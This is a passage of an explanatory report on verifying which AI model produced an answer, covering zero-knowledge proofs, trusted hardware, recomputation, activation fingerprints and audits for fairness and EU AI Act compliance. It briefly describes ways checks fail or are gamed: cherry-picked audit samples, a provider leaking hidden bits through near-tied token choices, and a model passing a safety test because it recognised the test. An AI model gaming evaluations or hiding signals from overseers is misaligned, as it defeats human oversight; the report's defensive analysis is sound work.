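For a simple statistical model (logistic regression), the third phase took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated an average time of 9.7 seconds per request over a million requests, which adds up to 112 days of computing.

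OATH assumes that customers are real and give true information, including which group they belong to. It also assumes that the provider, auditor and customers don't collude.

Confidential-PROFITT, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proves that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint. *FairZK* (2025) derives a fairness score from the model's weights and summary figures about the data, so the prover doesn't have to run the model on each person.

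### One model, two samples

Suppose a regulator allows a lender's approval rates for groups A and B to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The lender commits to a sample of 1,000 applicants from each group. The model approves 600 from group A and 570 from group B, or 60 and 57 percent. To avoid fractions, the prover multiplies everything out and shows that

> 100 · |600 · 1,000 − 570 · 1,000| ≤ 5 · 1,000 · 1,000

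The left side is 3 million and the right side is 5 million, so the lender passes with a gap of 3 points.

Now suppose that the model approves 90 percent of applicants who have a permanent job and 40 percent of those who don't, in both groups. The committed sample contains 400 people with permanent jobs from group A and 340 from group B. This produces the approval rates above:

> Group A: 0.9 · 400 + 0.4 · 600 = 600
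>
> Group B: 0.9 · 340 + 0.4 · 660 = 570

Among the lender's real applicants, however, 40 percent of group A but only 20 percent of group B have permanent jobs. In a sample with these proportions, the model still approves 600 people from group A, but only 0.9 · 200 + 0.4 · 800 = 500 from group B. The gap is now 10 points, and the lender fails, although the weights and their fingerprint are the same as before.

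If the lender supplied the first sample, it may have chosen people from group B with better jobs than usual, or used old records. The proof is valid either way. The auditor could supply the sample instead, but Franzese and colleagues point out that collecting one takes time and money, and that a dishonest auditor could choose data that make a fair model fail. OATH therefore lets the provider choose the calibration data and later measures the gap on real requests. The lender in this example would pass the first phase and fail the third.

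A certified result may not hold on fresh data if the developer knows the sample beforehand. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends test data that are independent of the model and its training data.

Even an honest random sample can misestimate the gap between groups. With 1,000 people per group and a measured gap of 3 points, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.3 points, so the gap among all applicants could be 7 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,700 people per group. The cryptographic error in the proof is negligible by comparison, so a larger sample would improve reliability more than a stronger proof would.

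### From legal duties to proofs

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to link such proofs into a chain that would help a company show that it obeys the law. Most were thinking of the EU AI Act, which places strict duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* matched existing cryptographic tools to the stages of building and using a model, and called for common standards and data formats. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) reported in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that nobody had built the whole chain. Most of the research they surveyed dealt with inference, and little of it covered data preparation or training.

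The three researchers who wrote the survey then helped to build ZKMLOps, a program that organises the steps of an audit and can work with different proof systems. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a bank that must show an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model.

The bank first records the purpose of the audit, the stage it concerns, the proof system it chose and why. It then commits to the model and to a set of approved inputs, and proves that the committed model produced the stated score from one of those inputs. The auditor receives the proof, the key needed to check it and the two commitments.

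Proving took 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and 0.7 seconds for one with 7,800, the size meant to represent the bank's model. It took about 7.8 seconds for each of five versions of MobileNet, which had 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters. The five times hardly differ because the software padded all five computations to the same size, so they are weak evidence of how proving time would grow for larger models. The tests covered only inference, and the developers call the broader aim of governing a model's whole life "aspirational".

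Even with a valid proof, the bank's auditor would still have to find out where the approved inputs came from, decide whether the proven statement matches what the regulator requires, and confirm that the bank's live service runs the committed model. ZKMLOps relies on other tools for that last check. Challenges like those of South and colleagues could also help by checking one answer at a time.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) lists the main duties for high-risk systems as risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is the easiest of these to prove, because once somebody has chosen a test and a pass mark, the proof only has to show that the system gave enough correct answers. For robustness, a certificate like FairProof's could show that small changes to the input don't reverse a decision, though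 so far only for tiny networks. Compliance with some data governance rules could also be proved, such as a rule that a committed dataset must contain at least a certain share of records from each region. Proving that the records are relevant or correctly labelled would require a precise test for those qualities, or people to judge them.

The other duties mostly concern what people do. A proof can show that a company committed to a risk assessment on a certain date, but not that the company looked for the right risks or was justified in accepting those that remained. The same is true of the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires. Human oversight depends on whether the person in charge understands the system and has the time and authority to overrule it. Transparency towards users requires giving them information they can understand, which a proof that hides the information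 can't do. Article 47 requires a company to declare that its system conforms to the law. A digital signature can authenticate this declaration, but the company remains responsible for its truth.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026), which tries to turn the Act's technical requirements into automatic checks, notes that risk management under Article 9 must cover a system's entire lifecycle. A single check at deployment would miss later changes in how a generative system behaves. A series of proofs could repeat the same measurements every month, but someone would still have to notice when a new use of the system required a different measurement.

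Even the duties that a proof can cover need interpretation first. The Act does not set a pass mark for a credit model's accuracy or specify the test. *Governance-as-Code* recommends declaring each interpretation, justifying it by the Act's wording and keeping the justification as evidence. This is sensible, because a regulator can then dispute the interpretation without disputing the proof.

### Questions that arise during an audit

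These prototypes show that developers of small models can prove precise audit results without revealing the model. However, auditors may not be able to write down all their questions in advance, because they often discover what to ask by looking at the evidence.

Suppose a face-recognition model correctly identifies 950 of 1,000 people, an overall accuracy of 95 percent. It recognises 792 of the 800 people with light skin (99 percent) and 158 of the 200 with dark skin (79 percent). Someone who sees only the overall score cannot detect this difference.

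Whether anyone notices depends on how the developer publishes the result. In the simpler version of South and colleagues' scheme, the developer releases every individual proof and output, so outsiders can sort the outputs by skin colour even if the test wasn't about bias. But competitors could use the same outputs to train a copy of the model, so South and colleagues also describe a version that combines the proofs and reveals only the overall result. An auditor who sees only the 95 percent figure has to think of asking about skin colour without having seen the pattern.

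ZKAudit lets an auditor ask more questions after the developer has committed to the data and weights, by sending new functions. Each function needs its own proof, though, and the developer can refuse to answer. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect developers to refuse a function that would simply output the training data, but an auditor without a specific suspicion would most want to see that data.

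## What a valid proof leaves unproved

Suppose an AI company shows this sentence beside every reply, together with a valid proof of inference:

> The model answering you is the one the safety institute tested and found safe.

The sentence contains at least seven claims, and the proof establishes only one of them.

| Claim | What could establish it |
|---|---|
| Weights with the fingerprint c turned your request into this reply. | A mathematical statement, with a proof of inference |
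| The institute tested weights with the fingerprint c. | The institute's signature |
| The same instructions, filters and tools surrounded the weights during the test as now. | The institute's signature for the system it tested, and a mathematical statement for the present one |
| The model refused 990 of the 1,000 dangerous requests in the test. | A mathematical statement, once someone has fixed the requests and the marking |
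| The 1,000 requests came from real attempts to misuse AI. | A signature from whoever collected them |
| The test would have revealed the dangers that matter. | Nobody can write this as a statement |
| A model with this score is safe enough for the public. | Nobody can write this as a statement |

An institute computes a digital signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the institute and that nobody has changed it since. The message may still be wrong, so for some of these claims the user has only shifted their trust from the company to the institute. That is usually an improvement, because the institute doesn't save money when the company serves a cheaper model.

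### Whose fingerprint it is

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof of inference ties a reply to a set of committed weights but not to any outside reference model. A company could publish the fingerprint of a model that no institute has seen, and all its proofs would still be valid. Gong and colleagues also found that a proof of correct inference does not establish how much computation a provider performed.

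To close the gap between the proof and the test, the institute has to sign the same fingerprint that appears in the proofs. If it has the weights, it can compute the fingerprint itself. Otherwise it can demand a proof with each answer during the test. The signed message might read:

> On 1 November 2026 we tested weights with fingerprint c, in a system with description h, on test set T. They refused 990 of 1,000 requests. This certificate expires on 1 May 2027.

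The user's software can then check the signature, the expiry date and the proof, and confirm that c is the same in the signed statement and the proof. Solberg has Sable's users get the fingerprint from a public registry, along with a single hash of all the constants outside the weights. For an open model, anyone can recompute both values, so nobody has to trust the registry.

Users depend more on the institute when the model is secret. Sable's soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, which outsiders can't check without seeing the weights. The company would have to prove this bound once for each release.

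The institute also has to test the integer version of the model, because proofs like Sable's cover only that version. A certificate for the floating-point original would carry a different fingerprint, and so would one for last month's version. Even a trivial update therefore requires a new signature, since the fingerprint doesn't show whether an update is trivial.

### False labels and false inputs

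Espejel's *Proof Validity Is Not Statement Validity* describes an AI model that inspects photographs of aircraft turbine blades. The proof establishes that a neural network ran and classified a blade as worn. The maintenance record must also establish that the approved version of the model examined a photo of this aircraft, from this inspection, using the approved threshold. If those details are only labels on a screen, someone can attach a genuine proof about one aircraft to the record of another.

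Espejel tried this with software in the style of EZKL, a tool for making proofs about neural networks. He started with a valid proof and changed seven details one at a time, such as the model's identity, the input or the output. Checking the proof alone exposed only the change to the proof's own public values. When a single commitment covered the proof and all the details, the check exposed all seven changes. The set-up almost guarantees this result, since a verifier can't detect changes to something it never receives. The test also doesn't show how many real products have the fault, though fixing it takes little effort.

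It only prevents later changes, though. If a mechanic enters the wrong aircraft number at the start, the commitment preserves the wrong number. The photo therefore needs evidence of its own origin, for example a signature from the camera. The prover can include this in the statement:

> The prover knows weights W and a signature s such that Com(W) = c, F(W, x) = y, and s is the camera's valid signature on the photo x, the aircraft's number and the time.

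If the software crops the photo before the model sees it, the signature no longer matches, so the proof has to cover the cropping too. For a loan application, an employer or tax office could sign the applicant's income. Such signatures give investigators a source to check, but they can't show that the mechanic pointed the camera at the right blade.

Genuine inputs can still be a misleading selection, like the lender's sample with unusually many people in permanent jobs. In an experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model certified as over 99 percent accurate on the audit data scored below 30 percent on fresh samples from the same distribution. They propose stricter security definitions that require a certificate to reflect how the model will behave in use.

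Fresh questions would quickly expose a model like that. If it is right 30 percent of the time, its chance of answering 20 new questions correctly is 0.3^20, or about 1 in 29 billion. The institute should therefore draw its questions after the company has committed to the weights, from a pool the company hasn't seen. The score will then hold for questions like those in the pool, but the institute still has to judge whether the public asks similar ones.

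### Filters, hidden instructions and tools

Users of a chat service rarely interact with a model's weights alone. The provider usually adds a *system prompt*, instructions that the model reads before the user's text. It may also run a filter, often a smaller model, that blocks dangerous requests or replies, and it may give the model tools such as web search. If the institute tested the model behind a filter and the provider later switches the filter off, the weights and their fingerprint stay the same, and every proof of inference remains valid.

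Sable handles the system prompt by disclosing it. The proof covers an exact sequence of tokens, and the user must receive all of them. If the provider adds hidden text at the front, the proof covers a different sequence and the user's software rejects it.

Many companies would rather keep their system prompts secret. In FlashProve-Next, Song has the provider commit to the hidden prompts together with the weights, the sampling rule and the procedure that divides text into tokens. The provider can then prove, without revealing the prompts, that it used them. An institute could read the prompts in private and sign the commitment to the whole configuration.

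Song excludes the truth of whatever an outside tool returns. A proof can establish that the model received a certain text as a search result, but the text may be false. The first version also excludes the output of other models, including external filters, although a provider could commit to a filter separately. Let s be the system prompt, and let G be a filter with weights V that gives each exchange a danger score. The statement then needs two conditions:

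> F(W, s, x) = y and G(V, x, y) < t

Here t is the score at which the provider must withhold the reply. The institute would have to sign the fingerprints of W, s and V and also the value of t, because a provider free to raise t could make the filter useless.

A model that works as an agent also needs a *scaffold*, a program that calls it repeatedly and connects it to tools. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for checking what work AI chips do, would require operators to get approval to run scaffolds as well as models. This makes sense because the same weights can do far more damage with access to a bank account than in a chat window.

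A proof usually doesn't show when or where the computation ran, either. Song points out that FlashProve-Next shows that the provider *holds* a valid record of the computation, whichever processor did the work. A hospital that must keep patient data in its own country would need other evidence of where the processing took place. Espejel suggests that each proof should come with a list of what it doesn't cover, so the hospital would at least know to ask about location.

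### Errors in the encoded program

Even a carefully bounded statement depends on equations that a programmer has to write. If the programmer leaves one out, people may not notice, because proofs of correct calculations still pass. For example, ZK-DeepSeek's check for square roots needs both R² ≤ N and N < (R + 1)². Without the second inequality, a prover could give any whole number from 0 to 5 as the rounded-down square root of 30 and still produce a valid proof, even though only 5 is correct.

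Solberg guards against this by proving that each building block of Sable's equations allows exactly one output for each input. The faulty square root would fail that test because it allows six outputs. Formal theorems such as FlashProve's add protection, but only for the parts of the system they cover.

Widely used proof software has had serious errors. The security company Zellic found two in gnark, a library for making proofs. One undermined soundness, and the other could in some cases reveal the private witness. The developers have fixed both. OtterSec (2026), another security company, reported that implementation errors in six proof systems let false statements pass, including a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

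These cases are a good argument for publishing the software that checks claims about a model's weights. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in the software while the company keeps the weights secret.

### Replacing the verifier's random choices

Most proofs about AI models use a hash function to generate the verifier's questions (the Fiat–Shamir method), and security theorems normally treat the hash outputs as truly random. Under that assumption, Solberg shows that a cheating prover's chance of success is at most the number of hashes it computes multiplied by an error of 2^−103. A prover that computed 2^64 hashes would have at most a 1 in 2^39 chance of success, or about 1 in 550 billion.

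But a hash function is a fixed public procedure, so the assumption is strictly false. It has worked well in practice, but cryptographers call it a heuristic because they can't prove that it always will. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov have now shown that it can fail for proofs that use GKR, the layer-by-layer method. For any hash function the designers choose, they construct a program for which the proof system accepts a false statement. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites this result as a reason for caution, and its own computer-checked theorem covers only the interactive protocol.

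The troublesome program has to be deliberately designed around the hash function, so the result is most worrying when the prover writes the program. A provider that has to use a standard architecture, in an encoding set by an independent body, has much less room to exploit the result.

Careless use of the method is probably a more common danger. In VRMaaS, Liao and colleagues stress that the hash must cover the entire public statement and every earlier commitment, or a prover could choose a public input to suit the question. Their system also hashes identifiers for the request, the verifier and the service configuration, so nobody can reuse a proof for another request. This prevents some of the false labels in Espejel's test.

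An auditor with a lot at stake can avoid the heuristic by sending the prover random numbers during the proof. But the proof then convinces nobody else, like a recording of Victor's game.

### Hard problems and the lattice results

The soundness of these proofs also depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. zkLLM's commitments and Groth16, a popular system with very short proofs, both depend on elliptic curves. According to the *Security and trust model* documentation for the proof toolkit ProveKit, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break Groth16 using Shor's algorithm.

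FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead. Cryptographers expect these to remain secure against quantum computers, although nobody has proved it. With the known quantum speedup, an attacker would still need around 2^128 steps to reverse a 256-bit hash, down from about 2^256.

If someone breaks the mathematics behind a proof system, people can forge proofs. Old proofs remain reliable only if an auditor checked and dated them before the break. The commitments to model weights may fail too, and a provider could then produce new weights that match an old commitment.

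Much of the cryptography supposed to resist quantum computers relies on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released several results about lattices. The most prominent is a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, including the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and digital signatures.

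The attack is *quasi-polynomial*. Ignoring constants, its running time for a structure of size n grows roughly like n^(log n). When n doubles from 256 to 512, this rises from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an exponential such as 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. But the constants matter a great deal. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and increase security in another way, so an advantage that appears as n grows doesn't directly apply to them.

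CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but can't yet tell whether they will make it practical. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, preferably at the highest security level each application can support. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), replied on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

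FlashProve and Sable don't use lattices, so the results don't affect their proofs. The institute's signature is more exposed, because the lattice-based ML-DSA is an obvious choice for a certificate that must stay reliable for years. The agency has also standardized SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built only from hash functions. Its signatures are 8 to 50 kilobytes, several times larger than ML-DSA's but still negligible next to an 18.8 MB FlashProve proof. With SLH-DSA, the security of both the certificate and the proof would depend on hash functions.

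Older proof systems face a less certain threat. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected systems, so someone who relies on elliptic-curve proofs can't tell from the statement whether those proofs are at risk. A provider can prepare by keeping hashed records of its replies, so that it could prove the same replies again with another system.

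### "Fair", "safe" and "aligned"

Better cryptography can't define "safe" in the company's sentence. "Fair" is easier because it has precise definitions, but they conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. It meets a standard of equal error rates because it makes no errors in either group, but it fails a standard of equal approval rates because those rates differ by 20 percentage points. To equalize them, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't.

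A prover can work with either standard, but choosing between them is a political decision. Once a legislature has chosen, the resulting statement is well worth proving, provided the sample is sound.

Similarly, "safe" might mean that no input makes the model produce a harmful reply. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, which allows about 10^518 prompts of 100 tokens. One harmful reply would refute the claim, and for an open model, someone who had found a dangerous prompt could even prove that it works without revealing it. But nobody knows of comparably short evidence that no such prompt exists. Somebody also has to define "harmful" as a program. In practice this would be another AI model, and a proof that it gave a reply a low danger score doesn't establish that the score was right.

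Developers can test a sample of requests instead, with the same limits as sampling training data. A model that gives no harmful reply to 1,000 randomly chosen requests could still have a true rate of almost 0.3 percent, or nearly 3,000 harmful replies a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, but people who want to misuse a model look for requests that produce harmful replies.

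"Aligned" is harder still, because it concerns a system's goals. One model might behave well in a test because it has the goals its developers intended, and another because it has recognized the test. Both could get the same score, with equally valid proofs. A developer could instead prove something about the model's internal activations, such as that a deception detector reading them stayed below a threshold during every reply. The prover already commits to those activations, so this might add few equations. But the proof would be only as reliable as the detector, and showing that the detector works is a scientific problem.

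Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list reliable evaluation, the verification of model properties, and the translation of governance goals into technical requirements as separate open problems. Progress on verification could even do harm if it gave an unreliable test the prestige of a mathematical proof. The company could reduce that risk by replacing "found safe" with the measurement and saying whose judgement the rest is:

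> Weights with the fingerprint c produced this reply. The safety institute tested them in November 2026, with the filter and system prompt in use today, and they refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The institute considers this good enough for public use.

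## Other ways to check a hidden computation

A proof of which weights produced a reply takes 40 to 95 times as much computing as the reply. Outsiders can use other methods that take less computing, but these require them to trust someone or the provider to show its secrets to someone.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip, designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The chipmaker puts a secret signing key into each chip during manufacture. When software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, called a *measurement*, and signs a report that contains the hash. *Remote attestation* means checking these reports.

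Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the steps for a private chat service. The user's computer first asks the server for a report, and the server returns signed evidence that it has a genuine AMD processor and Nvidia H100, both running in protected mode. The user's computer then compares the measurement of the server's software with the developers' published hash. If they match, it sends an encrypted prompt that only the protected software can decrypt.

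The chip runs the model in its usual floating-point format, so nobody has to convert it to integers. Most of the extra time goes into moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language-model workloads hardly slow down. But current systems are typically unsuitable for large-scale use of models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. Song says the method also ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to other AI chips such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

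The same reports can protect the weights. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, a separate keyserver holds the decryption keys and releases them only to a machine that has proved it runs trusted software. Whoever controls the keyserver decides which software counts as trusted. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers.

Trust in a signed report depends on the security of the chipmaker's keys and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated trusted hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that a user cannot tell where a server is. Physical attacks matter more for governance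 than for ordinary cloud customers. A hospital that rents a protected machine is mainly worried about intruders, but a regulator checking an AI company may be relying on chips in that company's own building.

The software can fail too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a TEE-based system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI. The audit found 28 issues. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of them completely and four partly, and deliberately left the other eight, which were all of low severity or informational. The computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based AI services and found nine recurring kinds of failure. According to Kang's *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026), a check could pass even though the service ran a different model, or even though nothing showed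 that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. The hardware may have signed an accurate report in such cases, but the checking software didn't connect it to the reply.

### Rerunning a sample

An overseer who has the weights can repeat some of the provider's work. As with sampled proofs, the provider first commits to its records. The overseer then picks a few entries at random, runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the results. Under MIRI's proposal, devices on the network cables would capture the evidence, and machines with no outside connection would rerun the samples. The proposal keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

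Rerunning an answer costs about as much as producing it, so rerunning 0.1 percent of answers adds about 0.1 percent to the computing bill. Proving the same sample with FlashProve adds 7 to 9 percent.

The rerun should ideally give exactly the same result, which is easiest if the GPU always adds numbers in the same order. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order with special GPU programs, which reduced throughput by about 20 percent. DeepSeek's developers wrote similar programs for their V4 model and describe the overhead as minimal. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the checker instead simulates the provider's processor, so the provider can leave its serving software unchanged. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent.

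If a computation can't be repeated exactly, the overseer has to accept small differences between runs, and a provider can exploit them. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, an honest machine might pick either, so a dishonest provider can send one hidden bit by choosing between them. Repeating this 8,000 times would send a kilobyte. Statistical checks can limit how much information leaves a data centre this way but can't reduce it to zero.

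The main difficulty is keeping the weights and users' conversations secret. An overseer who reruns the work on its own machines needs copies of both, and someone could steal them. If the provider owns the machines, the overseer can't be sure what they ran. One compromise is to let the overseer own the machine but limit how fast it can send data out. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years. The limit protects ideas much less well, since a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds to send.

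When the model is secret, the public also learns only what the overseer announces, so a citizen who distrusts both the company and the regulator gains nothing from this method. If the model were open, anyone could rerun a sample with the consent of the users whose conversations are in it.

### Fingerprints of a model's behaviour

A checker can compare a model's outputs with those of a reference copy without the provider's help, but in Cai and colleagues' experiment such tests usually missed quantized copies. A provider that cooperates can supply better evidence by recording some of the model's internal values, or *activations*, as it generates each reply. The checker then runs the finished text through a reference copy and tests whether the copy's activations are close enough to the recorded ones.

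The records can be small if they are compressed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the raw values from one layer take up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens, while a compressed fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. The checker can accept small rounding differences between runs, as long as its tolerance is tight enough to detect a different model.

Unlike a cryptographic commitment, such a fingerprint is of little use to someone without the model. Song notes that activation fingerprints work when the verifier has the weights, the full text the model read and the random seed, and that customers of closed models never have all of these. The method suits open models on rented servers. For a closed model, it gives an overseer a form of recomputation that tolerates larger discrepancies but, like ordinary recomputation, still requires access to the secret weights.

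### Computing on hidden data

Two other cryptographic methods often appear alongside zero-knowledge proofs but serve a different purpose. *Secure multiparty computation* lets several servers process data that none of them can read. Suppose a user wants to multiply the secret number 7 by a weight of 3, using arithmetic with remainders after division by 101. The user splits 7 into two random-looking shares, 40 and 68, which add up to 108, or 7 after division by 101. Each server gets one share and multiplies it by 3:

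> 40 · 3 = 120, which leaves 19
>
> 68 · 3 = 204, which leaves 2

The user adds 19 and 2 and gets 21, and neither server has learned the secret number. But if the second server returns 12 instead of 2, the user gets 31 and can't detect the error. Hiding the input doesn't prove that the servers calculated correctly. The two servers could also learn the secret number by combining their shares.

*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one server. The user encrypts the data so that the server can add and multiply the encrypted numbers, but only the user can decrypt the result. The server could still run a cheaper model than the one it claims to run, and the user would still receive a fluent answer.

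Both methods are slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) cites a homomorphic system that takes about 10 minutes to pass 128 tokens through BERT-Base, a model with only 110 million parameters. In the paper's own tests, a two-server system called SIGMA, running Llama 2 7B with a 128-token prompt, took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100.

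Proving the same computation in zero knowledge took zkLLM about 15 times as long as SIGMA took to run it, but newer provers are probably faster than SIGMA. The SIGMA test took roughly 25 picoseconds per parameter per token, compared with 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.69 for Sable. The newer systems benefited from faster GPUs and longer texts, but those alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

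The table compares the methods in their basic forms.

| Method | Extra computing | Who must be trusted | What stays secret | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 40 to 95 times the original work, for each answer proved | Nobody, if the cryptography and the checking software are sound | The weights; the checker sees the prompt and reply | Anyone who has the prompt and reply |
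| Trusted execution environment | Little for many language models | The chipmaker, whoever guards the machine, and the authors of the software | The weights from users, and prompts from the provider | Anyone, if the approved software's hash is public |
| Recomputation | About the cost of the original work for each answer checked, plus 0 to 20 percent on all work for repeatability | The overseer, to report honestly and keep secrets | Nothing in the sample from the overseer; the weights from the public | The overseer; for open models, anyone with the records |
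| Activation fingerprints | One pass through the model for each reply checked | The holder of the reference copy | The same as for recomputation | Whoever has the weights and the full text |
| Multiparty computation | 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | At least one server, not to share its data with the others; all of them, to compute correctly | The prompt and reply | Nobody |
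| Homomorphic encryption | 10 minutes per pass for a 110-million-parameter model | The server, to compute correctly | The prompt and reply | Nobody |

### Combining the methods

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that when an agent runs secret code, neither trusted hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof alone can show outsiders that the running code is safe. Trusted hardware can report which code the agent is running, but outsiders who can't read that code can't tell from the report whether it is safe. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that some code is safe without showing that the agent is running it.

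Running the audit inside a TEE can close this gap. The hardware signs the result together with a hash of the secret code, and users later check that the live service has the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this idea to safety benchmarks. The TEE loads the model and the test, runs the test, and publishes a signed score with hashes of the weights and the code. Each answer to a user then comes with a signed report showing that it came from the audited model. The safety institute in the earlier example could use this to test a model without receiving the weights or revealing its questions to the company.

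*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) extends the chain back to the source code. One signed report establishes that a program came from certain source code, and another that the same source code passed automated checks. Imamura's working prototype runs a security scanner on Python code. The user still has to decide whether passing the scanner means the program is safe.

Kang's project, Confine, addresses a different claim, that a service doesn't keep its customers' data. Providers call this "zero data retention", and several broke the promise in 2026. A proof of inference can't verify the claim, because a server can return the right answer and also save the prompt. A hardware report isn't enough either, since the approved software might log prompts. Confine therefore adds mathematical proofs about what the software can do.

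Verity is a service that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and was built so that its developers could verify it. They proved that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it goes back only through the requesting user's encrypted channel. The first property rules out leaks from one user's request into another's answer. Language models store intermediate results while they write, and if the software reused that memory carelessly, one patient's medical record could affect the next user's answer.

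Bastion uses an existing program, llama2.c, unmodified. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files and can send output only through one private channel. It holds for any weights with the layout of Llama 2 7B. A proof can rule out a behaviour in every possible run, which testing can't do, but both designs still depend on the hardware to confirm that the verified program is the one running. They also cover far simpler software than large providers use.

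Pal and colleagues use the privacy of an encrypted prompt to check that the provider ran the genuine model. The user hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and arranges the computation so that these tokens and the real text don't affect each other. A trusted party has already computed the genuine model's scores for the test tokens, for comparison. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it can't run the genuine model on those alone.

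The scores separate models clearly. The total difference between honest runs was at most 10.9, while a single step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471. Pal and colleagues recommend rejecting differences above a threshold of 15 to 20. The method is weaker against a provider that leaves out part of the prompt. If the provider skips half of a 100-token prompt with three test tokens added, it misses all three about one time in eight.

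To prevent this, their second protocol mixes one of 100 random patterns into the real tokens. A small trained program recovers the pattern from the model's final activations with about 99 percent accuracy, while a provider that skipped the work would have a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. But if the 1 percent errors occurred independently at each token, an honest provider would fail at least once in a 128-token prompt about 72 percent of the time. The user would have to accept some mismatches, which makes cheating easier. These checks add little overhead to private computation, so they make sense for someone who already uses it, but they are not a good reason to adopt it.

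Another way to save computing is to prove something only when people disagree. Suppose two companies run the same open model and return different answers. Each has committed to a record of 1,048,576 steps. A referee asks for their values at the halfway point and keeps the half in which the first disagreement occurs. After 20 rounds, one disputed step remains, and the referee can recompute it or demand a proof. The method works as long as at least one company is honest.

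A single provider with a secret model has no such rival. Its users can challenge answers themselves, as in South and colleagues' scheme, but they have little reason to suspect one answer over another, so their challenges amount to random sampling.

Anchuri and colleagues make the check faster. The provider commits to the intermediate values of a computation with a Merkle tree, then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama 2 7B, this reduced the time to produce the evidence from about 15 minutes per query to milliseconds, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*. The drawbacks are that the verifier sees the revealed values and has no direct evidence about the rest.

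### What providers offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a feasibility study, examined 20 ways to govern models in use, drawing on evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. For 15 of the 20, at least one large vendor already ran the underlying technology commercially, though often only in a basic form. For example, vendors report test results, but none of the evaluation services in the study signed them cryptographically.

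None of the four vendors offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Ansari put such proofs in the "research and development" category, which implies a wait of roughly five to ten years, because their overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Trusted hardware was rated as two to three years away. The technology exists, but none of the vendors offered it to customers who use models through their ordinary interfaces. Certificates tying each answer to the input, the weights and the protected machine were also in the five-to-ten-year category.

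These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and gave five of them the same rating. Ansari rated no method adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. For proofs of inference, this is presumably because no working product exists, since soundness is meant to hold against a hostile prover.

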